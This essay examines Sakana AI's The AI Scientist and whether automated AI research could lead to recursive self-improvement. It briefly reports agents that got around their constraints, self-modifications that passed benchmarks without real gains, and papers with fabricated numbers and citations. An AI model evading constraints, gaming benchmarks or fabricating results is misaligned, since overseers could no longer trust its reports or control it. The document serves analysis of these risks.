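# What Sakana AI's The AI Scientist shows about automating AI research

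## What The AI Scientist does, and what it would take to automate AI research

The AI Scientist is software that does machine-learning research. A person gives it a topic, and it proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiments, writes a paper with figures and references, and grades the paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. One of its papers scored above the acceptance threshold of a workshop at a large conference. Workshops are smaller meetings with a lower bar for papers than the conference itself.

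*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of The AI Scientist. *Nature* received the article on 8 July 2025, accepted it on 11 February 2026 and put it online on 25 March 2026. Six of its eight authors (Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Tjarko Lange, Yutaro Yamada, Shengran Hu and David Ha) are employees of Sakana AI or consultants to it. Jakob Foerster of Oxford declared no competing interest. The principal investigator, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, took no pay from Sakana AI. He also had an affiliation with Google DeepMind, which had no part in the project, and has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). Sakana AI has opened a laboratory for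 the same purpose. Most of the people who know the system first-hand therefore stand to gain if others see it as the start of a major advance. That is a reason for caution about their forecasts, but not for doubting their numbers, and they report many of the system's failures.

The system exists in two versions, and the *Nature* article covers both. In August 2024 Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, released a version that starts from code a person has written, the "template". In April 2025 Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, released a template-free version that writes its own starting code, and this is the one that produced the workshop paper. (A successor followed in October 2026, when Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, presented a pipeline built on newer coding agents.)

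### From a topic to a finished paper

The AI Scientist runs on existing foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, trained by other companies. The team built a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, code and tools around a model that let it act over many steps. A foundation model inside a scaffold is an agent. The distinction between scaffold and model matters because a scaffold can be improved by editing text and code, whereas improving a model's weights requires more training.

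A run begins with an archive of ideas, which the model expands in batches by varying or extending the ideas already there. In the template-based version, each entry has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the model's own scores out of ten for the idea's interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The approach comes from open-endedness research, a branch of AI in which researchers try to build programs that keep producing new and varied things without a fixed target.

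The system then checks whether the idea is novel. The model has up to ten rounds to search Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and each search returns the ten best matches with their abstracts. If the model finds a paper that overlaps heavily with the idea, the system discards the idea. If it has searched enough and found none, the idea counts as novel. This is a fairly weak test. It catches an idea already published in similar words, but it can easily miss an old idea that goes by another name, since the model that had the idea also chooses what to search for.

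The experiments come next, and here the two versions part ways.

In the template-based version, a person supplies a small working experiment. One template trains a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on the works of Shakespeare, which takes a few minutes. Another trains the kind of model used in image generators on two-dimensional patterns of points shaped like a circle, a line, a pair of moons and a dinosaur. Each template also includes a plotting script and a blank paper. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on whichever foundation model the user picks, then edits the code. It plans up to five experiments and runs them in sequence, with a limit of two hours each. When a run crashes or times out, the error message goes back to Aider, which can try up to four times to fix the problem. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in the style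 of a lab journal and uses the results to plan the next experiment.

Lu and colleagues put the cost of running The AI Scientist in 2024 at under $15 a paper. The yields are in the technical supplement to the *Nature* article, which also circulates with the full supplement under a different author order, as Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, 51 ideas on the point-pattern template produced 37 papers that compiled, for about $250. With GPT-4o, the same number of ideas produced only 16, because the model struggled with LaTeX, the field's typesetting language. Two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek Coder and Llama-3.1 405B, produced 28 and 20. A run of this kind took about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

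The template was the weak point because a person had to write a new one for each topic, and the system was autonomous only within the code it was given. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues gave a second reason for the redesign, which was that the research tended to be short-sighted because each experiment built directly on the one before. A bad early choice stayed in the project until the end.

### The search tree

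In the template-free version, the model first writes something like the abstract of a grant proposal. It searches the literature while forming the idea, whereas the older version checked only afterwards. The model is prompted to propose work that needs no more resources than an academic lab would have. It then writes the first experiment script from scratch, and the system runs a tree of attempts instead of a single line of experiments.

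Each node in the tree contains one attempt's plan, script, results and plots, along with comments on all of these. The model writes the plan and the script, and the system runs the script immediately. If the script crashes, the system stores the error message and marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the saved results and passes the plots to a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. If that model finds a missing legend, an unclear label or a misleading chart, the system also marks the node as buggy. Nodes that pass both checks are marked as non-buggy.

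The system grows the tree by picking several nodes at a time and giving each a child. The child is an attempt to repair its parent if the parent is buggy, or to improve it otherwise. The system prioritizes buggy nodes with a preset probability. Among the non-buggy nodes, GPT-4o picks the most promising based on their metrics, how training progressed and how the plots look. The new nodes run in parallel, each for at most one hour.

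This happens in four stages, each with its own tree:

1. A preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic prototype runs.
2. Hyperparameter tuning, that is, finding good values for settings such as the learning rate, which a researcher fixes before training.
3. The research plan itself.
4. Ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to find out which of them matter.

The research plan and ablation stages each run until their budget runs out. At the end of every stage, a language model chooses the best node, which becomes the root of the next tree, and the system repeats that experiment with different random seeds to get averages and standard deviations. The sources disagree about when the tuning stage ends. Lu and colleagues say it ends once the training curves settle and the code has run on at least two datasets. In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues say it ends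 once the code beats a baseline on metrics that the language model chose right after generating the idea.

For the workshop run, the four stages could use up to 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes, 57 in all. At up to an hour each, running them one after another could take more than two days. Lu and colleagues report that with nodes running in parallel, the whole paper takes from several hours to over 15, although the supplement gives 15 hours as the limit the team had set. The tree search uses test-time compute, which is computing power used to run a trained model on a task rather than to train it.

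The AI Scientist's tree search is similar to that of AIDE, an earlier agent for machine-learning engineering. AIDE gives every node a numerical score, such as accuracy on held-out data, and searches for higher scores. Research is harder to automate because a project has no such score, so The AI Scientist relies on a language model to rank nodes and choose the best one from each stage. If the model judges research poorly, or misses a bug that leaves the plots looking fine, nothing else in the run would catch the mistake.

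Lu and colleagues show one real tree, from a run on suppressing features that a network learns quickly, so that it doesn't rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that gives the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. If most of the 7s in a set of handwritten digits happen to be red, a network may learn "red" long before it learns the shape of a 7, and then fail on a green one. The idea in this run was to slow learning on particular weights so that the network would not come to rely on the easy feature.

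To test this, the root node built a colour-biased version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its descendants made changes typical of a student project. One fixed a crash during training, made the shortcut in the data more pronounced and added CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. Another tuned the strength of the suppression. Another rebalanced the combinations of colour and digit so that none would be empty. Further nodes added Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background serves as the shortcut, replaced some skewed data splits, switched to a pretrained network and fixed an array-handling error. The last stage varied the length of the warm-up period, the strength of the penalty and the way it adapts during training.

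About half of the steps that Lu and colleagues annotate are repairs to code or data, and none of the steps is a change of hypothesis. The tree explores many ways to carry out a single idea.

The supplement gives numbers for a similar run, which tested penalising an image classifier for being sensitive to a suspected shortcut such as colour. The run measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and colour where the classifier does worst. In the best node from the tuning stage, the new method reached 95.4% on the easy dataset, coloured digits, against 94.4% for ordinary training. On the hard dataset, coloured pictures of clothing, it reached 31.1% against 31.5%. The project went ahead, as it might have with a human researcher. But differences this small can easily be noise, and a system that must end each run with a paper is unlikely to stop because of that.

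### Writing and reviewing

In the template-based version, Aider fills in a blank paper section by section from the notes and plots, then spends up to 20 rounds searching for work to cite, writing a reason for each citation. The template-free version drafts the whole paper in one pass, then revises it several times using feedback from a program that checks the LaTeX and a vision-language model that compares each figure with its caption. The template-based version could not view its own plots. The prompts also include the venue's requirements, which for the workshop were a four-page limit and a focus on pitfalls and negative results.

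Finally, the Automated Reviewer, a language-model program, grades the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It writes five separate reviews, with scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. Another call to the model, acting as the area chair who oversees a conference's reviewers, merges the reviews and accepts or rejects the paper. The authors find that its decisions match those of real conferences about as well as human reviewers match one another.

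Different models do different jobs, because the team found in small pilot runs that Claude was best at code and the GPT series at planning, analysis and writing. This is the line-up that Lu and colleagues give for the template-free version:

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Having ideas; criticising experiment code | OpenAI's o3 |
| Planning experiments and writing their code | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
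| Choosing which working node to extend; checking plots, figures and captions | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Writing the paper | A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 |
| Reviewing the paper | OpenAI's o4-mini |

This line-up of models cannot have produced the workshop paper, because the supplement's identifier for Claude Sonnet 4 is dated 14 May 2025 and the preprint reporting the workshop result had already come out in April. Yamada and colleagues also list Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code generation, and that model presumably wrote the code for the workshop paper. Even the newer line-up was about ten months old when *Nature* published the article, so the results show what could be done with models from 2024 and early 2025.

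During a run, one program moves the project from stage to stage and starts every experiment without human intervention. Before the run, people set the topic and prepare any dataset that is not in the usual online collection. For the workshop, they also chose which ideas to pursue and, afterward, which papers to submit.

In the 2024 design, a finished idea goes back into the archive with its review, and later ideas can build on it. Lu and colleagues wrote that this could in principle continue as an open-ended loop, much as a human research community builds on its own literature. The loop adds papers and scores to the archive but leaves the foundation models and the scaffold unchanged, so the system gains more earlier work to draw on but does not modify itself.

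### What automating AI research would mean

Automating AI R&D means having AI systems do the work that improves AI systems: coming up with ideas, writing code, running and analysing experiments, and deciding what to do next. The AI Scientist does most of this on a small scale. However, it produces papers, which don't improve any AI system until someone uses what is in them.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could help design still more capable ones. The loop can involve more than a single program rewriting its own code, which is how people often picture it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says it could run across a whole research organisation, including agents, people, automated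 tests and computers. The paper defines RSI by whether the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. By that standard, even a large and growing share of AI-written code or AI-run experiments is not by itself evidence of RSI.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a finer distinction, which *ReSI* (2026) adopts. A program can modify itself without getting better. It can also improve at its task within a fixed algorithm, while its method of improving stays the same. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases where each new version is also better at optimising the versions after it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies much the same test to agents that run complete research workflows. Such agents can make their products, such as a training procedure, more efficient without making the research process itself more efficient.

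*From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a lower bar. It holds that weak loops, with people still in them, are arguably running already, and takes "AI Scientist" systems as a sign that loops with less human involvement may be possible soon. This doesn't really conflict with the higher bar, as long as it is clear which kind of loop is meant. A weak loop speeds up a process that people drive. Whether it could continue without them is a separate question that depends a good deal on what the AI is improving.

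The term "self-improvement" is too broad to help much here. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), researchers use it for models that revise their own draft answers, models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that do AI research. Three targets matter for this question.

The easiest target is an agent's scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own scaffold while the foundation model inside stays frozen. An agent can test such a change within hours and use it at once. But *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that the frozen model limits how much rewriting the scaffold can help. The same paper distinguishes rewriting the scaffold from using more test-time compute, which searches within what the model and scaffold can already do. The AI Scientist's tree search is a form of test-time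 compute, so a bigger tree may produce a better paper but leaves the system unchanged.

A better training method is more valuable because it can help every model later trained with it. In 2024, Sakana AI and partners at Oxford and Cambridge had a language model invent DiscoPOP, an algorithm for training models on preferences between answers. But a new method doesn't improve existing models, so someone has to pay for another training run before the gain appears.

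The most demanding target is for AI systems to design and train a successor foundation model. They would have to choose the data and architecture, decide how to use a very large computing budget, and get thousands of smaller decisions right. According to the survey, Anthropic describes this as the point at which AI "closes the loop". It is also the target furthest from what The AI Scientist attempts with its one-hour experiments.

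### Five links in the loop

For a loop of this kind to close, five things have to hold:

1. AI produces a research result without people.
2. The result is correct and new.
3. The result improves an AI system.
4. The improved system does research better.
5. Each round yields at least as much as the last.

With the first three, a company has useful AI R&D automation, and its models may improve faster. A self-reinforcing process requires all five. Each can fail while the ones before it hold, so success with the earlier ones is little evidence that the later ones hold.

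*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that any claim of autonomy should specify how much human involvement there is and where it occurs. This is good advice for The AI Scientist, because people do nothing during a run but a fair amount before and after it. Choosing the best of several outputs is much less work than doing the research, but it still requires a judgement about quality, which the AI would have to make in a closed loop.

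A system that can produce complete papers may still produce ones that are wrong or repeat old work. In The AI Scientist, language models make nearly all the judgements about correctness and novelty. They check novelty, choose the metrics, pick the best node and do the final review. That may be enough for a single paper, because people read it afterwards. In a loop without human readers, the next round builds on any error the models miss.

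The fourth link is that the result has to make the system that does the research better at research. Most papers that are correct and new, whether by people or machines, never change how anyone builds an AI system. Even a real improvement may be to a different kind of system. If the method in the run on fast-learning features had worked very well, image classifiers would rely less on colour and background, but the language models that wrote the code for that experiment would be no better at writing the code for the next one.

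For the last link, suppose the first round of the loop raises the system's research ability by *g*, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. The total gain is then *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). If *r* is below 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) but never exceeds it. With *r* at one half, the total gain is at most twice the first round's. If *r* equals 1, each round adds the same amount, and if *r* is above 1, each adds more than the last. Even with *r* at 1, progress slows over time if each round takes longer than the one before.

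*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a fuller model, which allows for a delay before an improvement produces benefits and for research problems that change as AI gets more capable. In that model, self-amplifying growth begins when the whole research system crosses a stability boundary, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that anything that needs physical work, such as making better AI chips, will dampen the self-improvement loop. The same AI system could therefore set off a runaway process in one setting and a brief spurt in another, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find and how long each must wait for hardware.

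## Sakana AI's reading: a first step towards AI that builds AI

Sakana AI and its co-authors forecast that later versions of The AI Scientist will do much better research than this one, and that such systems will eventually improve the AI models they run on. Nearly all their evidence concerns the first forecast. The second is a plan, backed by a laboratory, a roadmap and some early experiments. Sakana AI has a commercial interest in both, since it sells an AI research assistant and access to its own models, has taken investment from companies such as Citi, and is hiring for its work on self-improvement.

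### The *Nature* article and the company's announcement

In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues call the accepted workshop paper "a milestone in the centuries-long scientific endeavour", and write that it signals "the dawn of a new era" in which discovery no longer belongs to people alone. But they also say plainly that the system doesn't yet meet the standard of leading conferences, or consistently meet that of workshops. They list naive ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among its common failures.

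The researchers expect better models to fix many of these problems, though not necessarily all. AI systems have remained easy to fool and prone to stating false things with confidence. If that continues, people will not be able to rely on reports from a system like The AI Scientist. The researchers also say it is unclear how far AI can produce ideas comparable to the great conceptual leaps in science.

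In its announcement of the article, Sakana AI makes most of the same points in stronger words. It says the system "occasionally" produces naive ideas, which the article describes as a common failure, and it leaves out the article's doubt about conceptual leaps. It also calls the article's "clear trend" of better papers from newer models a "clear scaling law".

In AI research, a scaling law is normally a formula that predicts how far a model's error will fall as developers add data, parameters or computing power. The trend in the article relates Automated Reviewer scores to each model's release date. A release date is only a rough proxy for capability, and nobody can extrapolate from it the way a lab can from a planned training budget. "Scaling law" is therefore too strong a term, even if the trend is real. The Vector Institute, where Clune is a faculty member, also used the term and described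 the present system as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a July 2026 blog post that AI agents drafted and people edited.

The boldest claim in the company's announcement is that once a new capability starts to work, "it becomes superhuman surprisingly soon". Lu and colleagues wrote more cautiously that such capabilities often improve over a few years and can exceed human performance.

The careful version is easier to defend. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, became Sakana AI's chief scientific advisor in September 2026 and spoke at a symposium in Tokyo the following month. In the edited talks that Sakana AI (2026) published, he says that there are superhuman chess players, Go players and mathematicians behind the screen, but no robot that comes close to doing a plumber's job. Machine-learning research happens almost entirely on computers, where progress has been fast, and this counts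 in the company's favour. But most research lacks the clear test of success that a chess game or a proof has.

### Why later versions should be better

The authors don't set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to this:

1. Every stage of a research project now runs without people.
2. The quality of the papers rises with the quality of the foundation models.
3. Foundation models are improving fast.
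4. So later versions of The AI Scientist will be much better than this one.

The argument doesn't depend on the workshop paper being good, so a critic who finds the paper dull hasn't really answered the argument. Even a weak paper shows that the pipeline runs from end to end. The team can then put newer foundation models into the scaffold as they come out, and other companies pay to train those models.

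People picked the most promising outputs at each stage before the workshop submission, which is an obvious objection to calling the system autonomous. Lu and colleagues reply that this only saved money, because without the selection the system would have produced the same papers in the same form, along with others, at a greater total cost. They are right that the system did the research, but a system that works without people would also have to do the selecting.

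For rising quality, the authors rely on the Automated Reviewer, whose scores go up with newer models and with more test-time compute.

As evidence of rapid progress, Sakana AI cites falling costs and an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every seven months. It infers that many of the system's problems with implementing and debugging experiments may soon go away. If anything, the estimate now looks too cautious, since METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, on tasks that largely involve software.

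If all three premises hold, it is hard to deny that later versions will be better. How much better is less clear, because the argument only supports progress on problems that better models reduce. Crashing code is one such problem, but confident errors that no later stage catches and a shortage of original ideas may not be. This is the weakest point of the argument, and the authors themselves name both problems as open.

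The argument also stops at better papers, which need not improve the language models that wrote them.

### From better papers to self-improvement

Clune, the project's principal investigator, sees the article as "the dawn of a new chapter in human history", according to UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*. He is most excited about what could come next. In UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), he says that with more research, the system could give rise to "entire scientific communities of AI agents". Each discovery could build on the system's earlier ones, as happens among human scientists, and this could continue indefinitely. Clune expects this to be the next major scientific revolution.

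This is the 2024 version's archive on a much larger scale, with many agents adding to a shared literature. It could greatly speed up science without being RSI, just as human scientists have built on one another's discoveries for centuries while their brains have stayed much the same.

Shengran Hu, a doctoral student at UBC and a co-author of the article, told UBC Science that The AI Scientist could improve itself by using its discoveries "to become better at making further discoveries". To do so, it would have to make some discoveries about its own scaffold or about training language models. Hu says the work "points toward" this, but does not claim that the system already does it.

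### The RSI Lab and its roadmap

In June 2026 Sakana AI opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo to redesign how people develop AI, using AI itself. The announcement, *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a loop in which an AI Scientist would run on what the company calls agent-native models, and its research would produce the next, better generation of them. Developers design these models from the start to act over many steps, whereas most earlier models began as chatbots.

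The roadmap has four phases:

1. **Agent-native models.** The lab builds these models, together with simulators of the world.
2. **The AI Scientist.** The models carry out research from start to finish.
3. **Recursive self-improvement.** AI agents write, benchmark and verify the code of their own underlying models, which starts a cycle of upgrades that runs by itself.
4. **Democratized AI.** Countries and institutions without giant data centres use the same methods to build the AI systems they need.

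The AI Scientist comes before RSI on this list. Sakana AI treats it as a necessary part of the loop, and does not say that anyone has closed the loop. The RSI phase also requires far more than The AI Scientist has done. Agents would have to work on the architecture of foundation models and verify their own changes, while The AI Scientist relies on a language model's judgement for most such checks.

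The company also has not followed the order of its own list. The AI Scientist already exists, but it runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sakana AI announced only in October that it would train a language model series from scratch. In June, then, neither half of the loop was in place, because The AI Scientist relied on other companies' models and was not building models itself. To show that the second half is feasible, the company points to its other projects, including LLM-Squared (which produced DiscoPOP), the Darwin Gödel Machine and ShinkaEvolve, a program that evolves code.

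Sakana AI also believes that RSI is achievable with modest computing power, though heise online's news report *AIs that program themselves* questions whether it can offset the advantage of the largest data centres. The company doesn't present success as certain. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff RSI Lab* calls the lab a "moonshot effort".

In two years of building such systems, Sakana AI has also seen self-improvement go wrong. Evolutionary loops drifted away from the kind of data they started with, some self-modifications passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and some agents found ways around their constraints. The company calls these failures the central engineering problem of RSI and promises to publish negative results. The benchmark failures matter most for the forecast, because if a change can raise the score without improving the system, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring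 changes may improve little besides its benchmark performance.

### The company's position in October 2026

At the October symposium, Sakana AI's researchers were more specific and generally more cautious than the earlier announcements had been. According to Sakana AI's (2026) record of the event, chief executive David Ha outlined a plan to train a language model and a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an environment. The two models will work together on hard tasks, and an AI Scientist will refine them in a self-improvement loop.

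Takuya Akiba, the chief scientist, introduced the language model, provisionally named Sakana Sawara. Sakana AI said it planned to start training a small version in December 2026 and release its weights in spring 2027 if all went well, with a larger version to follow. Sawara will serve as a base for products and RSI research. Because the lab will know the model's data and training recipe completely, it can try many more kinds of self-improvement on Sawara than on another company's model.

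Akiba also gave the clearest account of why automating research should lead to better models. He sees progress in language models as the product of computing power and research efficiency, which is how much a team learns from each experiment. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs take only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI uses for research and development. Most of the total goes to trial and error. If so, a team that learns twice as much from each experiment progresses as fast as a team with twice the computing power, and an AI Scientist could do the work of choosing good experiments.

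This is a good argument for automating AI research, but it doesn't favour Sakana AI in particular. A larger company can also use AI to raise its efficiency, and it still has more chips.

Akiba then described how the loop might begin. His team already uses AI in its research, though probably not the company's own models. Soon some of that AI could be Sawara, which could help develop the next version of itself. Akiba would call this partial RSI, though he admits that depends on the definition. He hopes Sawara will take over more of the process in time.

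Schmidhuber, who is also involved with the RSI Lab according to Sakana AI's *Company Info*, defined RSI more strictly in his keynote. Much like Yampolskiy, he requires the system to get better at improving itself, and he also requires a signal from its environment about how well it is doing. He traced the idea to a design he published in 1990, in which one network learned to predict what would happen in the world and another chose the actions. The second network was a kind of artificial scientist that earned a reward for finding situations in which the first still had something to learn, so its reward depended on what happened when it acted. The AI Scientist has real experimental results, but it uses a language model to pick out the promising ones.

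To meet Schmidhuber's definition, Sawara would have to help write a successor that is better at developing models than Sawara is.

Robert Lange, a lead author on the *Nature* article, compared automated research systems to hyperparameter tuning on steroids. He said they can rewrite code but don't have the range of ideas that human researchers have, and he wants systems that do more than improve benchmark scores. His comparison fits the search tree in the article, where the system repaired and extended its experiments but never changed the hypothesis.

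Lange also gave a reason to doubt that newer models will fix this by themselves. About 80% of his own research is trial and error, and most of it never reaches the finished paper, so language models have been trained on many results but very little of the work that led to them. He thinks researchers need to consider explicitly how to teach AI the scientific method, such as Karl Popper's principle that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. He also wants AI scientists that develop expertise in a particular field, and groups of them that work alongside people. If he is right, newer models may improve The AI Scientist's code much faster than its ideas.

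The Agentic Scientist, which Lange counts as the third version of The AI Scientist, can run by itself, but its design emphasizes people and AI refining hypotheses together. It also has safeguards against reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended). A paper written with it got into the main conference of ALIFE 2026, a meeting on artificial life, after the team checked every claim. That is a step up from a workshop, but people were involved in a different way, so the acceptance is weak evidence of what the system could have done alone.

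Sebastian Risi, another Sakana AI researcher, described closing the loop as an aim. In his plan, the Agentic Scientist improves a world model for robots, and results from real robots go back to the Agentic Scientist. An improvement counts only if it recurs in repeated tests, has statistical support and carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Risi added that the company is studying how collective intelligence could make RSI more effective and safer, an idea close to Clune's communities of agents. That autumn, Sakana AI published a post titled "Recursive Self-Improvement through Collective Intelligence".

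Risi's colleague Stefania Druga reported that the team had completed one cycle between simulation and reality on a simple example. They built a simulation from video of a real robot, used it to search for a good controller, tried the controller on the robot and fed the results back. A cycle like this can produce a better robot controller, but it doesn't make the AI that runs the search any better at searching.

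## Two other readings: automated paper writing, or automation by another route

Readers can accept every result in the *Nature* article and still disagree with Sakana AI's conclusion. Some critics think The AI Scientist automates the form of research more than its substance. Others, including professional forecasters and the head of Anthropic, expect AI to automate AI research very soon, but they base this on how the largest AI companies use their own models and hardly at all on The AI Scientist.

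### Papers without the work behind them

In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune contrasts the system with AI that helps with narrow tasks such as folding proteins: "We're saying the AI gets to be the scientist." Lu, Clune and their colleagues chose to test this with peer review, which they call "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of the system's work. They compare it to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human.

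Critics start from the point that a paper can pass for a human's and still be wrong. Reviewers read the paper but rarely the code, and they trust that the authors ran the experiments they describe, looked for bugs and read the work they cite. This trust is usually reasonable with human authors, because it is hard to write a convincing paper without doing most of the work. That connection is weaker when a system can write convincing papers cheaply. Its papers may still be correct, but looking correct is much poorer evidence of that than it used to be.

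Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, were among the first outsiders to test the system. They ran the 2024 version on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They had to write a template and supply two starting ideas, though they had expected to need only a prompt, and they thought this significantly limited the system's autonomy. They compared the resulting papers, some of which contained made-up numbers, to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They also warned that many reviewers and university instructors who only skim such papers might struggle to tell them from human work.

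Yet they call the system "a significant leap forward in research automation" and describe its faults as technical hurdles that later systems will probably overcome. Their study therefore supports the critics' view of what the 2024 version produced and Sakana AI's view of where the technology is going. The template-free version has since addressed their complaint about templates.

By the spring of 2026, an ordinary coding agent could do something similar. Julian Togelius, a New York University professor who works on AI and games, described an example in *Where we're at* (2026). He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to invent an idea in his field, run the experiments and write the paper without stopping to ask questions. After about an hour he had a paper that he found boring and rather thin, but he couldn't find any major errors. He thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at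 any of three games conferences, and pointed out that anyone with a $20-a-month subscription could produce a hundred such papers for the next deadline.

Peter Mawhorter, a fellow games researcher who avoids language models on ethical grounds, answered Togelius with a list of 18 faults in the paper and its code. He then revealed that he had made most of them up. He had found six real ones in a cursory look, including a citation to an article that does not exist and a discussion that contradicted one of the paper's figures. The invented faults were all mistakes that language models sometimes make, such as a bug in the path-finding code that returns incorrect lengths.

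Mawhorter's point was that nobody could tell the real faults from the invented ones without going through the code and the statistics. He thinks that work is the author's responsibility, and that doing it properly would take at least as long as writing the code from scratch, which would make the gain in productivity small or negative. He called the paper "research-shaped" because no human had understood what was in it. This was one paper by a different system, but the case is hard to dismiss because an expert in the field had read the paper and missed a fabricated reference.

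Mawhorter claims that somebody has to check the work, and that it isn't research unless a person understands it. The second claim may well be right about what conferences are for, but it matters less to a company that wants a better model. If an agent proposes a change to a training method, and model after model turns out better with it, the company benefits whether or not anyone can explain why. The first claim applies to companies too. How much of a burden checking is depends on how easily they can test a result by using it, and much of AI research is easier to test this way than a claim in a paper.

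Several scientists who spoke to the press about the *Nature* article were more concerned about science than about self-improvement. According to Briefly's *How to build an AI Scientist*, Jevin West called the system "a remarkable technological achievement" but warned that papers of modest originality could flood the journals. In Sachs's *AI researchers are coming* (2026), Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, said that not all scientists would regard the accepted study as an actual peer-reviewed article. Iryna Gurevych, another professor, saw the greatest risk in trusting AI-generated results too much. Lu and colleagues share some of these worries, listing overwhelmed reviewers, inflated research credentials and the reuse of other people's ideas without credit among the dangers of automated papers.

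Sachs also reports a warning from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett, who expect a "monoculture of science" if researchers rely on AI. AI might start only research that suits it, at the expense of projects that need more context. The same could happen in AI research. If agents make tuning and ablation studies nearly free, a laboratory will do more of them, and it could publish many more papers without producing more of the ideas that change how people build models.

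Some observers share the critics' complaints but see The AI Scientist as a much bigger advance than the critics do. Ying (2026), in *The AI scientist arrives*, counts it among three systems with which AI went from being a tool to being an autonomous research agent, but lists silent errors and failures of reproducibility among their persistent limits. These judgements are compatible, since a system can act by itself and still make errors that nobody notices.

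### Automation inside the largest companies

People who expect rapid automation can grant the critics nearly all of this, because their case doesn't rest on papers.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. On 2 April 2026, eight days after the *Nature* article went online, it brought its forecasts forward. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons for the change, which concern new models and METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The AI Scientist is not among the reasons.

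By August the group preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length of task an Automated Coder would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. If the uplift is *u*, they estimate how long *u* − 1 takes to double, and extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. An uplift of 1.5, for example, would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

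In November the group shortened its forecasts again, this time by a lot. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (This follows if 80% of the doubling is measured on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

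A factor of 1.7 is a bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and faster employees don't have any more of that.

The forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

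| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that people report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
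| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain a runaway loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

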